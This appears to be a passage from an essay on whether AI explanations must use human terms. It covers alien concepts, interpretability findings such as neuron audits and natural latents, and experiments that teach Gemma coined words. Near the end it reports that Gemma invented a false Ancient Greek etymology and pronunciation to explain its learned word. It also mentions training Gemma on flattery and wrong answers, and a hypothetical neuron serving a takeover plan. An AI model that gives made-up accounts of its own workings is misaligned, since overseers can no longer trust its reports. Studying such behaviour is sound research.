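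It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned about AlphaZero or only about chess. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the players could predict the program. But their task was to solve puzzles, and since AlphaZero is strong, anyone who gets better at chess will agree with it more often. Similarly, a child who learns long division by checking answers on a calculator will get better at predicting the calculator, but won't know how it works.

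The players probably did learn a little about AlphaZero itself. They saw that it would give up valuable pieces or weaken its own king's position for a long-term advantage, and one player called such an idea useful but "not natural". To find out how much of the gain came from understanding AlphaZero, researchers could ask players to predict its move in positions where it makes a mistake. Someone who had only become better at chess would fail to predict the mistake. Researchers would also have to check that the players had learned the concept that *v* represents, because different people could draw different lessons from the same four positions.

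In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that humans lack but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The results support this for some of the concepts that passed both filters. They provide little evidence about the 97.6% that failed the first filter, because the grandmasters never saw those concepts.

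Despite these limits, the study is a problem for the strict reading. The players got better at finding the moves without receiving a description of any concept, in existing or new words. Schut and colleagues say that people in other fields may need new language to learn what machines know, but that their study could bypass this need because chess champions are so good at learning from examples.

### Are pictures and positions "terms"?

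Someone who thinks explanations must use terms that humans understand can reply that pictures and chess positions are such terms. Anyone with normal sight can take in a photograph, and a grandmaster can probably take in a chess position faster than a paragraph about it. The experiments would then support this view, because people learned from representations they could understand. The grandmasters would have learned nothing from AlphaZero's weights if Schut and colleagues had not turned them into chess positions.

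This is a fair reply, and many who define explainability in "understandable terms" may have meant something like it. But it relies on the loose reading, on which any representation counts if the audience could take it in. It doesn't support the strict reading, because the examples contained no verbal descriptions, or the middle one, because nobody taught the participants new terms. So someone who makes this reply can't also insist that explanations of AI systems must be in plain words.

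What the loose reading rules out depends on what it means to take something in. If it only means perceiving a thing, the requirement is very weak. It would exclude only what people can't see or hear, or what is too long for them to get through, and nobody in the debate would disagree with that. The synthetic images in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment would meet it because participants could see them clearly, even though they answered wrongly 28% of the time.

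If taking something in means grasping what it shows about the system, the requirement is stronger but may be circular. Suppose the only evidence that someone has grasped the images is that they now predict the unit's behavior better. Then the claim is that a representation improves understanding only if it improves understanding, and no experiment could count against that.

A more useful version, between these two, requires people to know what the parts of a representation stand for. Andrew has to know which ball is Earth, and Borowski and colleagues' participants have to know which images activate the unit strongly. Researchers can check this separately from the prediction test, for example by asking people. People can also get it wrong. A participant who mixed up the two sets of images would keep choosing the wrong photograph until they noticed the mistake from the feedback.

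This version of the requirement does exclude some explanations for some audiences. A person who doesn't know the rules of chess would learn nothing from AlphaZero's positions, but might learn a little from a vague sentence about giving up pieces for a long-term advantage. For a grandmaster, the positions are almost certainly the better explanation. The requirement helps people choose a form of explanation for a particular audience, but gives no general reason to prefer words.

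It also excludes much less of what a system represents than it might seem to. AlphaZero's weights were useless to the grandmasters as a list of numbers, but the grandmasters could learn some of the concepts in those weights once the researchers had found positions to illustrate them. So people may be able to understand a concept even when they can't understand one representation of it.

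## Whether AI systems use concepts that human language lacks

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned ideas that nobody had put into words for them. But they were learning about a game they already knew, in which every piece and square has a name. If an AI system had alien content, meaning content that no human phrase of any length can express, an explanation in human terms would have to leave it out. The comprehensible-terms claim would then matter much more. Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems could have such content, but they don't claim that any existing system does.

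### Two imagined systems

Suppose people in some community are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather data, economic indicators, crime reports, social media posts and GPS records of traffic. The system identifies a crucial factor and finds it in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease, or a new one that only lacks a name. But it might be something that doesn't fit "disease", "violence" or any other category people have, and then the researchers would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

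Even then, the researchers would know that the system sorts things by whether they have some feature, much as the word "infected" does. Cappelen and Dever think people might learn the category from examples, or at least find a human category close enough to be useful.

Their other example lacks this help. A map-making system starts with ordinary maps and is free to improve its methods. Its projections become less and less natural to people. It abandons ordinary geometry, combines distances with times and political relations, and uses symbols that have meaning only in relation to one another. Nothing in the maps works like a name or a description any more, and eventually nobody can read them or translate them into anything recognisable as a map.

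A system that produces ordinary English could also have alien content. If a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", "high risk" might stand for a different category from the one English speakers mean by it.

The lifespan example assumes that no phrase of any length describes the cause. One reason to doubt this is that the system is a finite program, so someone could write out its rule as arithmetic on the records, just as 2*a* + *m* expresses the lender's rule. The formula might fill a library, but every symbol in it would be familiar. Cappelen and Dever could answer that people could use the formula to identify the cases the system picks out, but not to learn what those cases have in common. That seems right, since a doctor with the formula and a fast computer could flag every affected patient and still not know what was killing them.

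### Could anyone recognise alien content?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people could have no good reason to call something a language if they couldn't translate it. His argument relies on a method adapted from W. V. Quine, in which an outsider works out an unknown language using only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings. She assumes that the speakers are mostly rational and mostly right about what is in front of them, and looks for sentences in her own language that fit the same circumstances. Success shows that the language can be translated into hers, while complete failure leaves her with no evidence that the speakers' noises mean anything. By the same reasoning, if nobody could eventually read the map-maker's output, nobody would have a reason to call it a map.

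Cappelen and Dever answer that the method may fail even when there is clearly something to translate. An observer could see that a system is sorting objects intelligently and still find that no human category sorts them the same way. This is a good answer in the lifespan case, because if the people the system flags die younger than others, the system has found something real, and that evidence doesn't depend on translating anything. The map-maker is harder to test, though people could check whether a vehicle steered by its maps arrives where they sent it.

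Their other answer, which they consider more important, is that the method works only on things that have beliefs and desires, or that at least act rationally or know things. AI systems may do none of these. If so, a failed translation would show that the method was unsuitable, not that the output was meaningless.

Anyone who gives this second answer needs a reason other than beliefs and desires to think the output means anything. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the problem with Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying it's snowing. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings differently, from the positions of their quartz crystals. To rule out such claims, Cappelen and Dever ask whether the proposed source of meaning could play the role that meaning plays. They compare this to deciding what counts as a recession. Creatures without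 banks or money could have a recession if their bartering slowed down, but not if they all needed haircuts. The data-mining system passes this test much more easily than the rock does, since people can use its output to find out who is at risk.

### Human words for alien things

In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) argues that human languages can represent anything that any language can. The article, published in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, replies to a 2024 book by the philosopher Matti Eklund. In a separate work, *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund considers AI systems as language users that may be very different from humans. A human sentence such as "Socrates is wise" presents the world as containing an object with a property. According to Eklund, reality might also have a structure without objects and properties, one that people could describe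 from the outside but only an alien language could present as it is.

Suppose angels speak a language with concepts that human language lacks, and one of them uses the word "flurg". Richardson points out that a person can say, "Let F refer to whatever angels refer to with 'flurg', if it refers to anything." F is then part of a human language. People often introduce names this way, for instance when they call whoever robbed the grocery store "Pete the Robber".

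Eklund replies that F may pick out the right thing without representing it in the same way. For example, someone could define the letter "A" to mean that Socrates is wise, but the letter would not show that the statement is about a person and a quality. Richardson answers that this depends only on how people read the letter. If they let its crossbar stand for Socrates and the rest for being wise, "A" shows the structure as well as the sentence "Socrates is wise" does. People could also stipulate that F has the same logical form as "flurg", whatever that form is. Richardson accepts that this may be impossible in practice and claims only that nothing rules it out in principle.

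Richardson thinks humans would still lack one kind of understanding. A person understands an utterance indirectly by knowing that it means such-and-such, and directly by having the thought itself on hearing the words. Humans could understand "flurg" indirectly, but understanding it directly might take mental abilities they don't have. Richardson therefore defines a language as alien if understanding it directly requires mental resources that understanding human languages doesn't. Humans may still be able to understand an alien language directly. For example, a language that people could follow only by forming mental images would count as alien if no human language requires this, even though most people can form images.

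The stipulation about logical form is the weakest step, since a person who says that F has the form of "flurg" still doesn't know what that form is. But the distinction between the two kinds of understanding is useful even if that step fails. If the researchers call the cause of the falling lifespans F, they can write "F is spreading north", and every word of the sentence belongs to their language. But the new word alone doesn't help them predict which town F will reach next. They can easily add the word, but they may be able to think of F only as the thing the system found.

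### What networks seem to have learned

These examples show at most that alien content is possible. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reviews the evidence about real networks. Freiesleben defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. By this definition, "smartphone" wasn't a human concept a hundred years ago, and hunters 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody understands today. So a concept that is non-human now can become human later.

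Engineers often take a network that has learned one task and adapt it to another with little new data. This works well, so the network must have learned features more general than quirks of its original data, though these need not be features that people use.

A more direct method is to look for a particular human concept. Researchers collect images that show the concept and images that don't. They find a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets, then check whether moving along it changes the network's answers. Using this method, researchers found that one classifier relied on colours such as red and yellow to recognise fire engines. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), quoted in AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for a broad range of human chess concepts and reported when and where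 these appeared during training. Schut and colleagues later found concepts in the same program that were more typical of its play than of grandmasters' play.

Such methods can easily mislead. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses one that compares the part of an image that activates a unit with regions labelled from a fixed list of concepts. Researchers used it to conclude that a network trained to recognise places such as hangars and airfields had also learned the concept "airplane". But the best match on a list may still be wrong. Räz writes that the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" instead of a plane. An outsider learning a language faces the same difficulty in Quine's example, where a word that speakers use whenever a rabbit runs past could mean "rabbit" or "part of a rabbit". Räz thinks researchers can partly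 overcome the problem by combining several methods and using artificial images. For example, they could test whether the unit also responds to a picture of a shiny tube that isn't a plane.

Freiesleben also found the matches unimpressive. The researchers had counted any overlap above 4% between the active region and the labelled region as a match, and even the best examples overlapped by only about 30%. Freiesleben also requires that removing a part of the network damage its ability to use the concept the part supposedly represents. In a follow-up study, removing such units lowered accuracy on the relevant category by only about 8% on average.

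The main evidence for non-human concepts comes from images that fool networks but not people. In a well-known case, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to see. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that such errors can arise from patterns that predict the right answer in ordinary photographs but that people don't rely on, so the errors don't necessarily show that the network has learned something faulty. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that people don't use most of the concepts that are useful for prediction.

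One of Freiesleben's examples is a texture typical of sweaters, which people ignore because other features are easier to recognise from a distance. This texture is still far from alien content, because people can see it and the words "a texture typical of sweaters" already describe it roughly. The invisible noise on the panda is a better candidate. Freiesleben regards it as an open question whether humans could come to understand what networks respond to in such cases.

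Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, worries about networks that succeed by using a feature that holds up well on new data but for which no human has a concept. This is the opposite of the problem illustrated by Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Researchers already look for networks that get the right answers by similar tricks. Boge prefers not to credit networks with concepts at all, and writes instead of "functional concept proxies", parts of a network that provide abilities like those that concepts give people, but that sometimes fail in revealing ways.

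Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, a computer game about folding proteins, who wrote that the AI system AlphaFold had improved predictions of protein structure without directly increasing people's understanding of how structure depends on sequence. This is probably the closest real counterpart to the lifespan example. It shows that prediction can improve faster than understanding, but not that human language can't express the missing concepts. Boge himself says that no human has the relevant concept yet.

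### Neurons with one main job

Researchers have long debated whether people can understand a network's individual neurons. One neuron in an early image network became famous for responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded from cases like this that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped spread that view, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these researchers had misread the evidence.

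IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cats' faces and car fronts is detecting the pointed, V-shaped outline they share. The same neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. Cammarata thinks neurons take on related tasks as training continues. One neuron in a language model responds to the letters "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself".

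Cammarata also made a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". By Cammarata's estimate, about 90% of the poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In the much older GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns against treating these results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. The two figures come from different models, and only the 90% figure counts poles.

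*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with the features that researchers extract by training a second network to separate a model's activity into more interpretable parts. The neurons were just as sparse, which means, roughly, that a few of them can account for a given piece of behaviour. Together with Cammarata's figures, this result weakens Freiesleben's doubts about single units, which were based mostly on older image networks.

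Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but thought it used too loose a standard for what counts as a single meaning. Nanda also worries that knowing part of what a neuron does won't give researchers a complete understanding. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks.

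For the question of alien content, the more important point is that a neuron can have one main function that people cannot name. A neuron that responded only to the unknown cause of the falling lifespans would have one function, but nobody could say what it was. A neuron that responded to cats and to cars for no common reason would have two functions, both easy to name.

Cammarata's audit provides some evidence about naming, since an auditor presumably has to describe a neuron's job before counting it as a single job. If so, people and their AI tools found descriptions that seemed to fit about nine in ten of the poles. The descriptions may still be rough. "Pointed shapes" is a helpful summary of the cat-and-car neuron, but nobody could use it to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to a particular pool table. Similarly, the label "three or more applications" left out the role of house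 moves in the lender's rule. The unexplained poles are an obvious place to look for alien content, though some of them may have ordinary jobs that nobody has identified yet.

Concepts that human language lacks could also lie in combinations of neurons. Schut and colleagues represented each of AlphaZero's chess concepts as a direction across many internal numbers. People could be able to name what each number represents without having a name for what the numbers represent together.

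### Explanatory optimism

Even if a network has concepts that nobody can express today, people might come to understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this hope the principle of explanatory optimism. On the strong version, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence whose knowledge falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class"; on the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions allow people good explanations, memory aids and other tools, and plenty of time.

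Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that the principle is true. They present it as a conjecture that researchers already rely on when they try to work out a network's mechanisms, and they ask others to define its terms and prove it. The researchers' reliance on the principle is not evidence for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think many of these researchers should consider doing something else if the weak version is false.

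The principle is also hard to test because nobody has defined the complexity class. The principle would be trivially true if the class included only systems that humans can understand, while the strong version would be a very ambitious claim if the class included every possible machine.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi model explanatory optimism on the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch has suggested that minds might be universal explainers in a similar way. The comparison is weakest on understanding, because a person could simulate a network by doing all its arithmetic without learning why it gives the answers it does. To support explanatory optimism, someone would have to show that people can always find a shorter or better organised account.

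Cammarata's figures give the weak version some support, if the descriptions of neurons are accurate. They are much weaker evidence about the strong version, which would also have to hold for the unexplained remainder and any important concepts spread over many neurons.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a narrower result about when one mind's concepts must be available to another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who reason perfectly with probabilities. Both observe the same two variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and assign the same probability to every combination of values these could take. But each explains the observations with their own latent variable, something inferred rather than observed, such as the bias of a coin. Alice wants to know when someone could calculate her latent from Bob's, whichever one Bob uses.

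The answer depends on two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once the latent is known, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ), where Λ is the latent.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Anyone can estimate the temperature from one reasonably large portion of the gas, which satisfies redundancy. Once they know the temperature, they can learn almost nothing more about a distant portion from the exact motion of the molecules in the first, which satisfies mediation.

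To illustrate the conditions, suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two types of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches of 1,000. Alice's latent is the type of coin, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the two batches. Given the type, the batches are independent. Either batch is also enough to identify the type almost with certainty, since it will contain around 900 heads or around 100. Bob may never have thought about types, but if he describes the coin by how its weight is distributed, or just remembers the number of heads in the first batch, Alice's type still follows from what he knows.

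Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if both latents mediate, Alice can be sure of calculating hers from Bob's if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it can be calculated from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone. When Bob's latent is fixed at some value, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, because his latent mediates. Anything calculated from *X*₁ alone is then independent of anything calculated from *X*₂ alone, so Alice's latent is independent of itself. If one of its values has probability *p*, then *p* = *p* × *p*, so *p* is 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's latent therefore leaves only one possible value for Alice's.

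Alice's guarantee requires redundancy because Bob is allowed to use *X*₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, since someone who already knows *X*₁ learns nothing from hearing it again. If Alice's guarantee holds for every latent Bob could choose, including this one, her latent must follow from *X*₁ alone. By the same reasoning, it must also follow from *X*₂ alone, and redundancy consists of these two conditions.

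The guarantee fails if each observation is a single flip. The type of coin still mediates between the flips, but one flip indicates the right type only 90% of the time. Bob can ignore types, note how the first flip lands, and expect the second to match it with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. His predictions are exactly the same as Alice's, but nobody can work out the type from his latent.

Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for small errors. In their example, Carol flips a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She makes 1,000 flips and notes the median, which here means whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000. The medians will nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits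 of uncertainty about the first median, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median. This direction of the argument requires only that the median be redundant, so it works even though the median leaves out how biased the coin is and therefore isn't a natural latent.

### What the theorem leaves open for human minds

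When this result is applied to explaining an AI system, Alice is the system and Bob is a person. If the system represents a natural latent, and the person's concepts fully account for the connection between the same two observations, then those concepts determine what the system represents, so it could not be wholly alien to the person.

However, the theorem assumes that both sides make the same predictions, and people often use AI systems because the systems predict better than people do. The researchers in the lifespan example can't foresee who will die young, so the theorem doesn't apply to what they want to understand. The theorem allows Alice and Bob to disagree about other observations, so it could still cover parts of the world that people and machines predict equally well, but alien content seems least likely to be a problem in those parts.

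People may also fail to meet the theorem's condition on Bob. Their concepts often leave part of the connection between two things unexplained, and nobody reasons perfectly with probabilities. The theorem's approximate version helps only if the errors are small.

Natural latents don't always exist, and a network may use other variables even where they do. Those variables may still be familiar to humans. When the theorem gives no guarantee, Alice's latent doesn't follow from some latent that Bob *could* use, but it may well follow from the one he does use. In the single-flip case, Bob might happen to think in terms of types of coin, as Alice does.

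Even where the guarantee holds, people can't necessarily use every concept that follows from what they know. In chess, the rules and the positions of the pieces determine the best move, but grandmasters who know both can still miss it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but doesn't limit its length or complexity.

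Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why different minds might converge on natural latents, though nothing guarantees that they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the observations, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it. As signs of convergence, they mention that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks seem to contain many human concepts. Language models are weak evidence for this, because they could have picked up human concepts from the human-written text they learn from. AlphaZero is better evidence, since it arrived at human chess concepts without seeing any human games. But it also arrived at ideas that world champions had to learn from it, so the convergence is only partial, at least in chess.

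## Learning new terms for a machine's concepts

People regularly learn new concepts, often along with words for them, so a mismatch between their concepts and a machine's need not last. Under the middle reading of the comprehensible-terms claim, an explanation may use terms the audience could learn, while the strict reading limits it to words the audience already knows.

Textbooks often define new words using old ones, and someone who holds the strict reading could reply that the old words then provide the whole explanation. But people also learn many words without a definition. A child learns "red" by seeing red things, and an adult who had never seen a colour could not learn the word from a dictionary. If some of a machine's concepts are like "red" in this respect, people could learn words for them, but a definition in familiar words would not be enough.

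### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever describe two ways people could deal with alien content in an AI system. *Bridging* means finding a human content that is close enough to the system's. *Integration* means acquiring the system's content and making it part of human language.

The easiest ways to connect human terms to a machine's concepts rely on similarity or overlap. Two speakers may associate slightly different things with the same name and still communicate, and a verbal description of a painting captures some of what the painting represents. Where there is neither similarity nor overlap, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for something that plays the same role. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" describes it, so they differ in meaning, but a listener who treats one as the other will still understand the speaker quite well. This approach is difficult to extend to AI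 systems because philosophers usually define the role of content by what it does for humans, such as explaining their actions.

In the example of the falling lifespans, doctors could bridge to the unknown factor with the phrase "at high risk of dying young", which would help them decide whom to examine, but not what to treat. In the lender example, a cut-off at two card applications is a bridge to the points rule, and gives the right answer for 17 of the 20 combinations. Bridging uses only familiar words, as the strict reading requires, but it introduces some errors, which won't matter for many purposes.

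A person who integrates the system's content avoids these errors because they end up with the system's own concept, but that concept is difficult to acquire.

### Two meanings for "gloobish"

An obvious way to integrate a system's content is to coin a word and let the system settle what it means. This is a form of deference, which is using a word to mean whatever someone or something else means by it. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two kinds with the invented word "gloobish":

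- **Semantic deference.** The system is mentioned in the meaning of the word. "Gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes".
- **Metasemantic deference.** The system settles which property the word stands for, but the word means only that property. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives words their meanings.)

In the lender example, "gloobish" means "has whatever feature the lender refuses people for" under semantic deference, and "has at least six points" under metasemantic deference. For now, both meanings pick out the same applicants. But if the lender lowers its threshold to five points next year, an applicant with two card applications and one house move will become gloobish under the semantic meaning but not the metasemantic one. Only people who use the metasemantic meaning could then say that the lender has started refusing applicants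 who aren't gloobish.

Cappelen and Dever think semantic deference is too easy to be much use. They imagine stipulating that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of Homer's *Iliad* mean in Greek. A person who knows no Greek can now use the word but has learned nothing about the poem. Similarly, a newcomer who hears that the lender refuses gloobish applicants learns only that it refuses the people it refuses. The newcomer therefore stays at 55% correct, the same as with no explanation.

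Cappelen and Dever want metasemantic deference because it would make the system's content part of human language, but they have two worries about whether people can defer to an AI system in this way. The first is that deferring may involve respecting someone and thinking that they know more, and an AI system may not know anything. This worry seems manageable, since people relied on thermometers long before anyone knew what temperature was, without having to respect them. The second is that deference may fix the meanings of words among humans but not between humans and a system whose outputs get their meaning differently. This worry is harder to dismiss, because nobody has settled what gives an AI system's outputs their meaning.

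Cappelen and Dever say people might also acquire a system's content without deference, by interacting with it for a while, if its outputs get their meaning from causal interactions. But if the meaning comes from conventions of truthfulness and trust, people might never acquire it, because the system may be unable to take part in such conventions.

Even successful metasemantic deference doesn't guarantee that a person understands the word. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still meant elms because he deferred to people who could tell them apart. Similarly, a newcomer's word "gloobish" could mean "has at least six points" without the newcomer knowing it. They would have a new word but would still be right in only 55% of cases.

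To do better, they have to learn to apply the word, and in this case six examples are enough. Suppose the lender's staff say that these applicants are gloobish:

- three card applications and no house moves
- two applications and two moves
- one application and four moves

and that these are not:

- two applications and one move
- one application and three moves
- no applications and four moves.

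If the newcomer assumes that an extra application or move never helps anyone get a loan, they can use these examples to work out the decision for all 20 combinations, although nobody has defined the word for them.

### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can't understand AI without new words. Their argument has roughly four premises.

1. People and machines have different concepts.
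2. Understanding and controlling a machine are therefore largely a communication problem, in which people have to refer to the machine's concepts and convey their own.
3. Communication requires concepts at a useful level of detail, and the words that survive in a language tend to be at such a level.
4. Familiar words for a machine's concepts encourage people to assume that the concepts match their own.

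Hewitt and colleagues assume the first premise, but they give an example. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, and its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. The program may have recognised a general pattern that no human had noticed. Critics might answer that such differences will disappear as models get larger and more like people. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems will probably increase the differences, because they will do things that people don't yet know how to do.

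To support the premise about detail, they compare a complete record of AlphaZero's calculations, which is too detailed to understand, with the statement that AlphaZero readily gives up material for a better position, which is too vague to be much use. "Doomscroll" is quite precise and "vibe" is quite loose, but people have enough occasions to use both. The premise shows that people need concepts between the two extremes, but not that they lack words for them.

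The last premise is about labels such as "sentiment neuron", the name OpenAI researchers gave to a unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, to remind people that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one. This is sensible, although a number would remind them just as well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter test, that new terms become useful when existing concepts fail to capture an important distinction. By that test, "sentiment" is good enough until someone finds an important difference between the machine's concept and the human one.

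Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that coining a word for a concept makes it easier to refer to but doesn't mean that people understand it. They show why new words would be convenient, but people could have a word for every concept in a network and still have most of the learning to do.

### Three early experiments

To show that the idea could work, Hewitt and colleagues taught new words to Gemma, a small open language model from Google. The first word meant keeping to a requested length. They asked Gemma for responses of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. None of its responses kept to the limits when the instruction used the ordinary word "ensure", but many did when they replaced "ensure" with the new word.

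The second word stood for variety. Gemma had to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. If it guessed at random, it would have a 69% chance of finding the right number within 10 guesses and a chance of over 99% within 40. But Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% after 100 guesses. When the prompt included the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

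In both experiments, people taught a machine a human concept that they already understood, such as a 600-word answer. The results are good evidence that a coined word can give people more control over a model, but they have little bearing on whether people need coined words to understand one.

The third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not good", it refused, with a warning about hazardous ingredients. Gemma gave the first kind of answer an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. The new word helped the researchers find out that Gemma gives refusals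 lower scores and seems to favor rich language, but they could report this in ordinary English.

### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

The same researchers and a fourth colleague developed the method further in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). Their version has four steps.

1. **Add a word.** A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word and give it the embedding of an unrelated one, such as "single".
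2. **Train only that word.** They freeze everything else in the model. They then take questions, add "Give me a … answer" with the new word in the gap, and pair each question with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts the new embedding to make the desired responses more likely.
3. **Ask the model what the word means.** They ask for synonyms, or put a dozen open-ended questions to the model and have a stronger model summarise its answers as an instruction.
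4. **Put the description back in.** They replace the coined word with the synonym or the instruction and see whether the model behaves in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

The training in step 2 works as follows. For any response *y*, let

*r*(*y*) = log *p*(*y*) − log *p*₀(*y*),

where *p*₀ is the probability the model gave the response before training and *p* is the probability it gives now. Training then tries to minimise

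−log σ(β[*r*(desired) − *r*(undesired)]) − log σ(β*r*(desired)),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The left-hand part gets smaller as the desired response gains on the undesired one. The right-hand part gets smaller as the desired response becomes more likely than it was, which prevents the model from succeeding merely by making the undesired response even less likely.

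Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma with seven simple concepts. In the table below, 0% means Gemma behaved as it normally does, and 100% means it showed the concept as strongly as the training examples did.

| Concept | Coined word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long answers** | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| **Short answers** | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| **Single-sentence answers** | 98% | 98% | 86% |
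| **Frequent use of "like"** | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| **Flattery** | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| **Refusals** | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| **Wrong answers** | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| **Average** | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the coined words, although nobody had trained Gemma to describe them. This is impressive, but it weakens the case for new words, because a paragraph of ordinary English had most of the same effect. People could also already name all seven concepts; the researchers had produced the training examples with plain instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". Finding English descriptions for a concept that no human has would be a much harder test.

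### The word "lack"

Researchers trained a new word on single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms. One was "lack", which surprised them. When they followed questions with "Give me a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and added "Repeat."

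The word "lack" also shortened responses from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger Google model that had never seen the coined word. Its median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects models much as the coined word does, though the two seem unrelated to people. Hewitt adds in a blog post about the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, that "lack" matched the terse tone of the coined word better than an explicit request for a single sentence did.

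Every English speaker understands the word "lack", so an explanation that used it would meet the strict requirement. But someone who heard that Gemma had learned to give "lack answers" would probably expect answers with something missing rather than short ones. A familiar word helps people understand a machine only if it has roughly the same meaning for both. People have to learn what "lack" does to Gemma, just as they would with a coined word, and its familiarity may make this harder by suggesting the wrong meaning.

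### When a model's description of its word is misleading

Gemma's explanation for choosing "lack" was that the coined word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and it included a guide to pronouncing the word. Both the etymology and the pronunciation were invented. They would have misled a reader who trusted them, although one of the synonyms that came with the explanation turned out to be useful.

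Many of the other synonyms seem to reflect the word whose embedding the researchers started from. The new word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The new word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma listed "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The synonyms may therefore describe each word's original meaning as well as its learned one.

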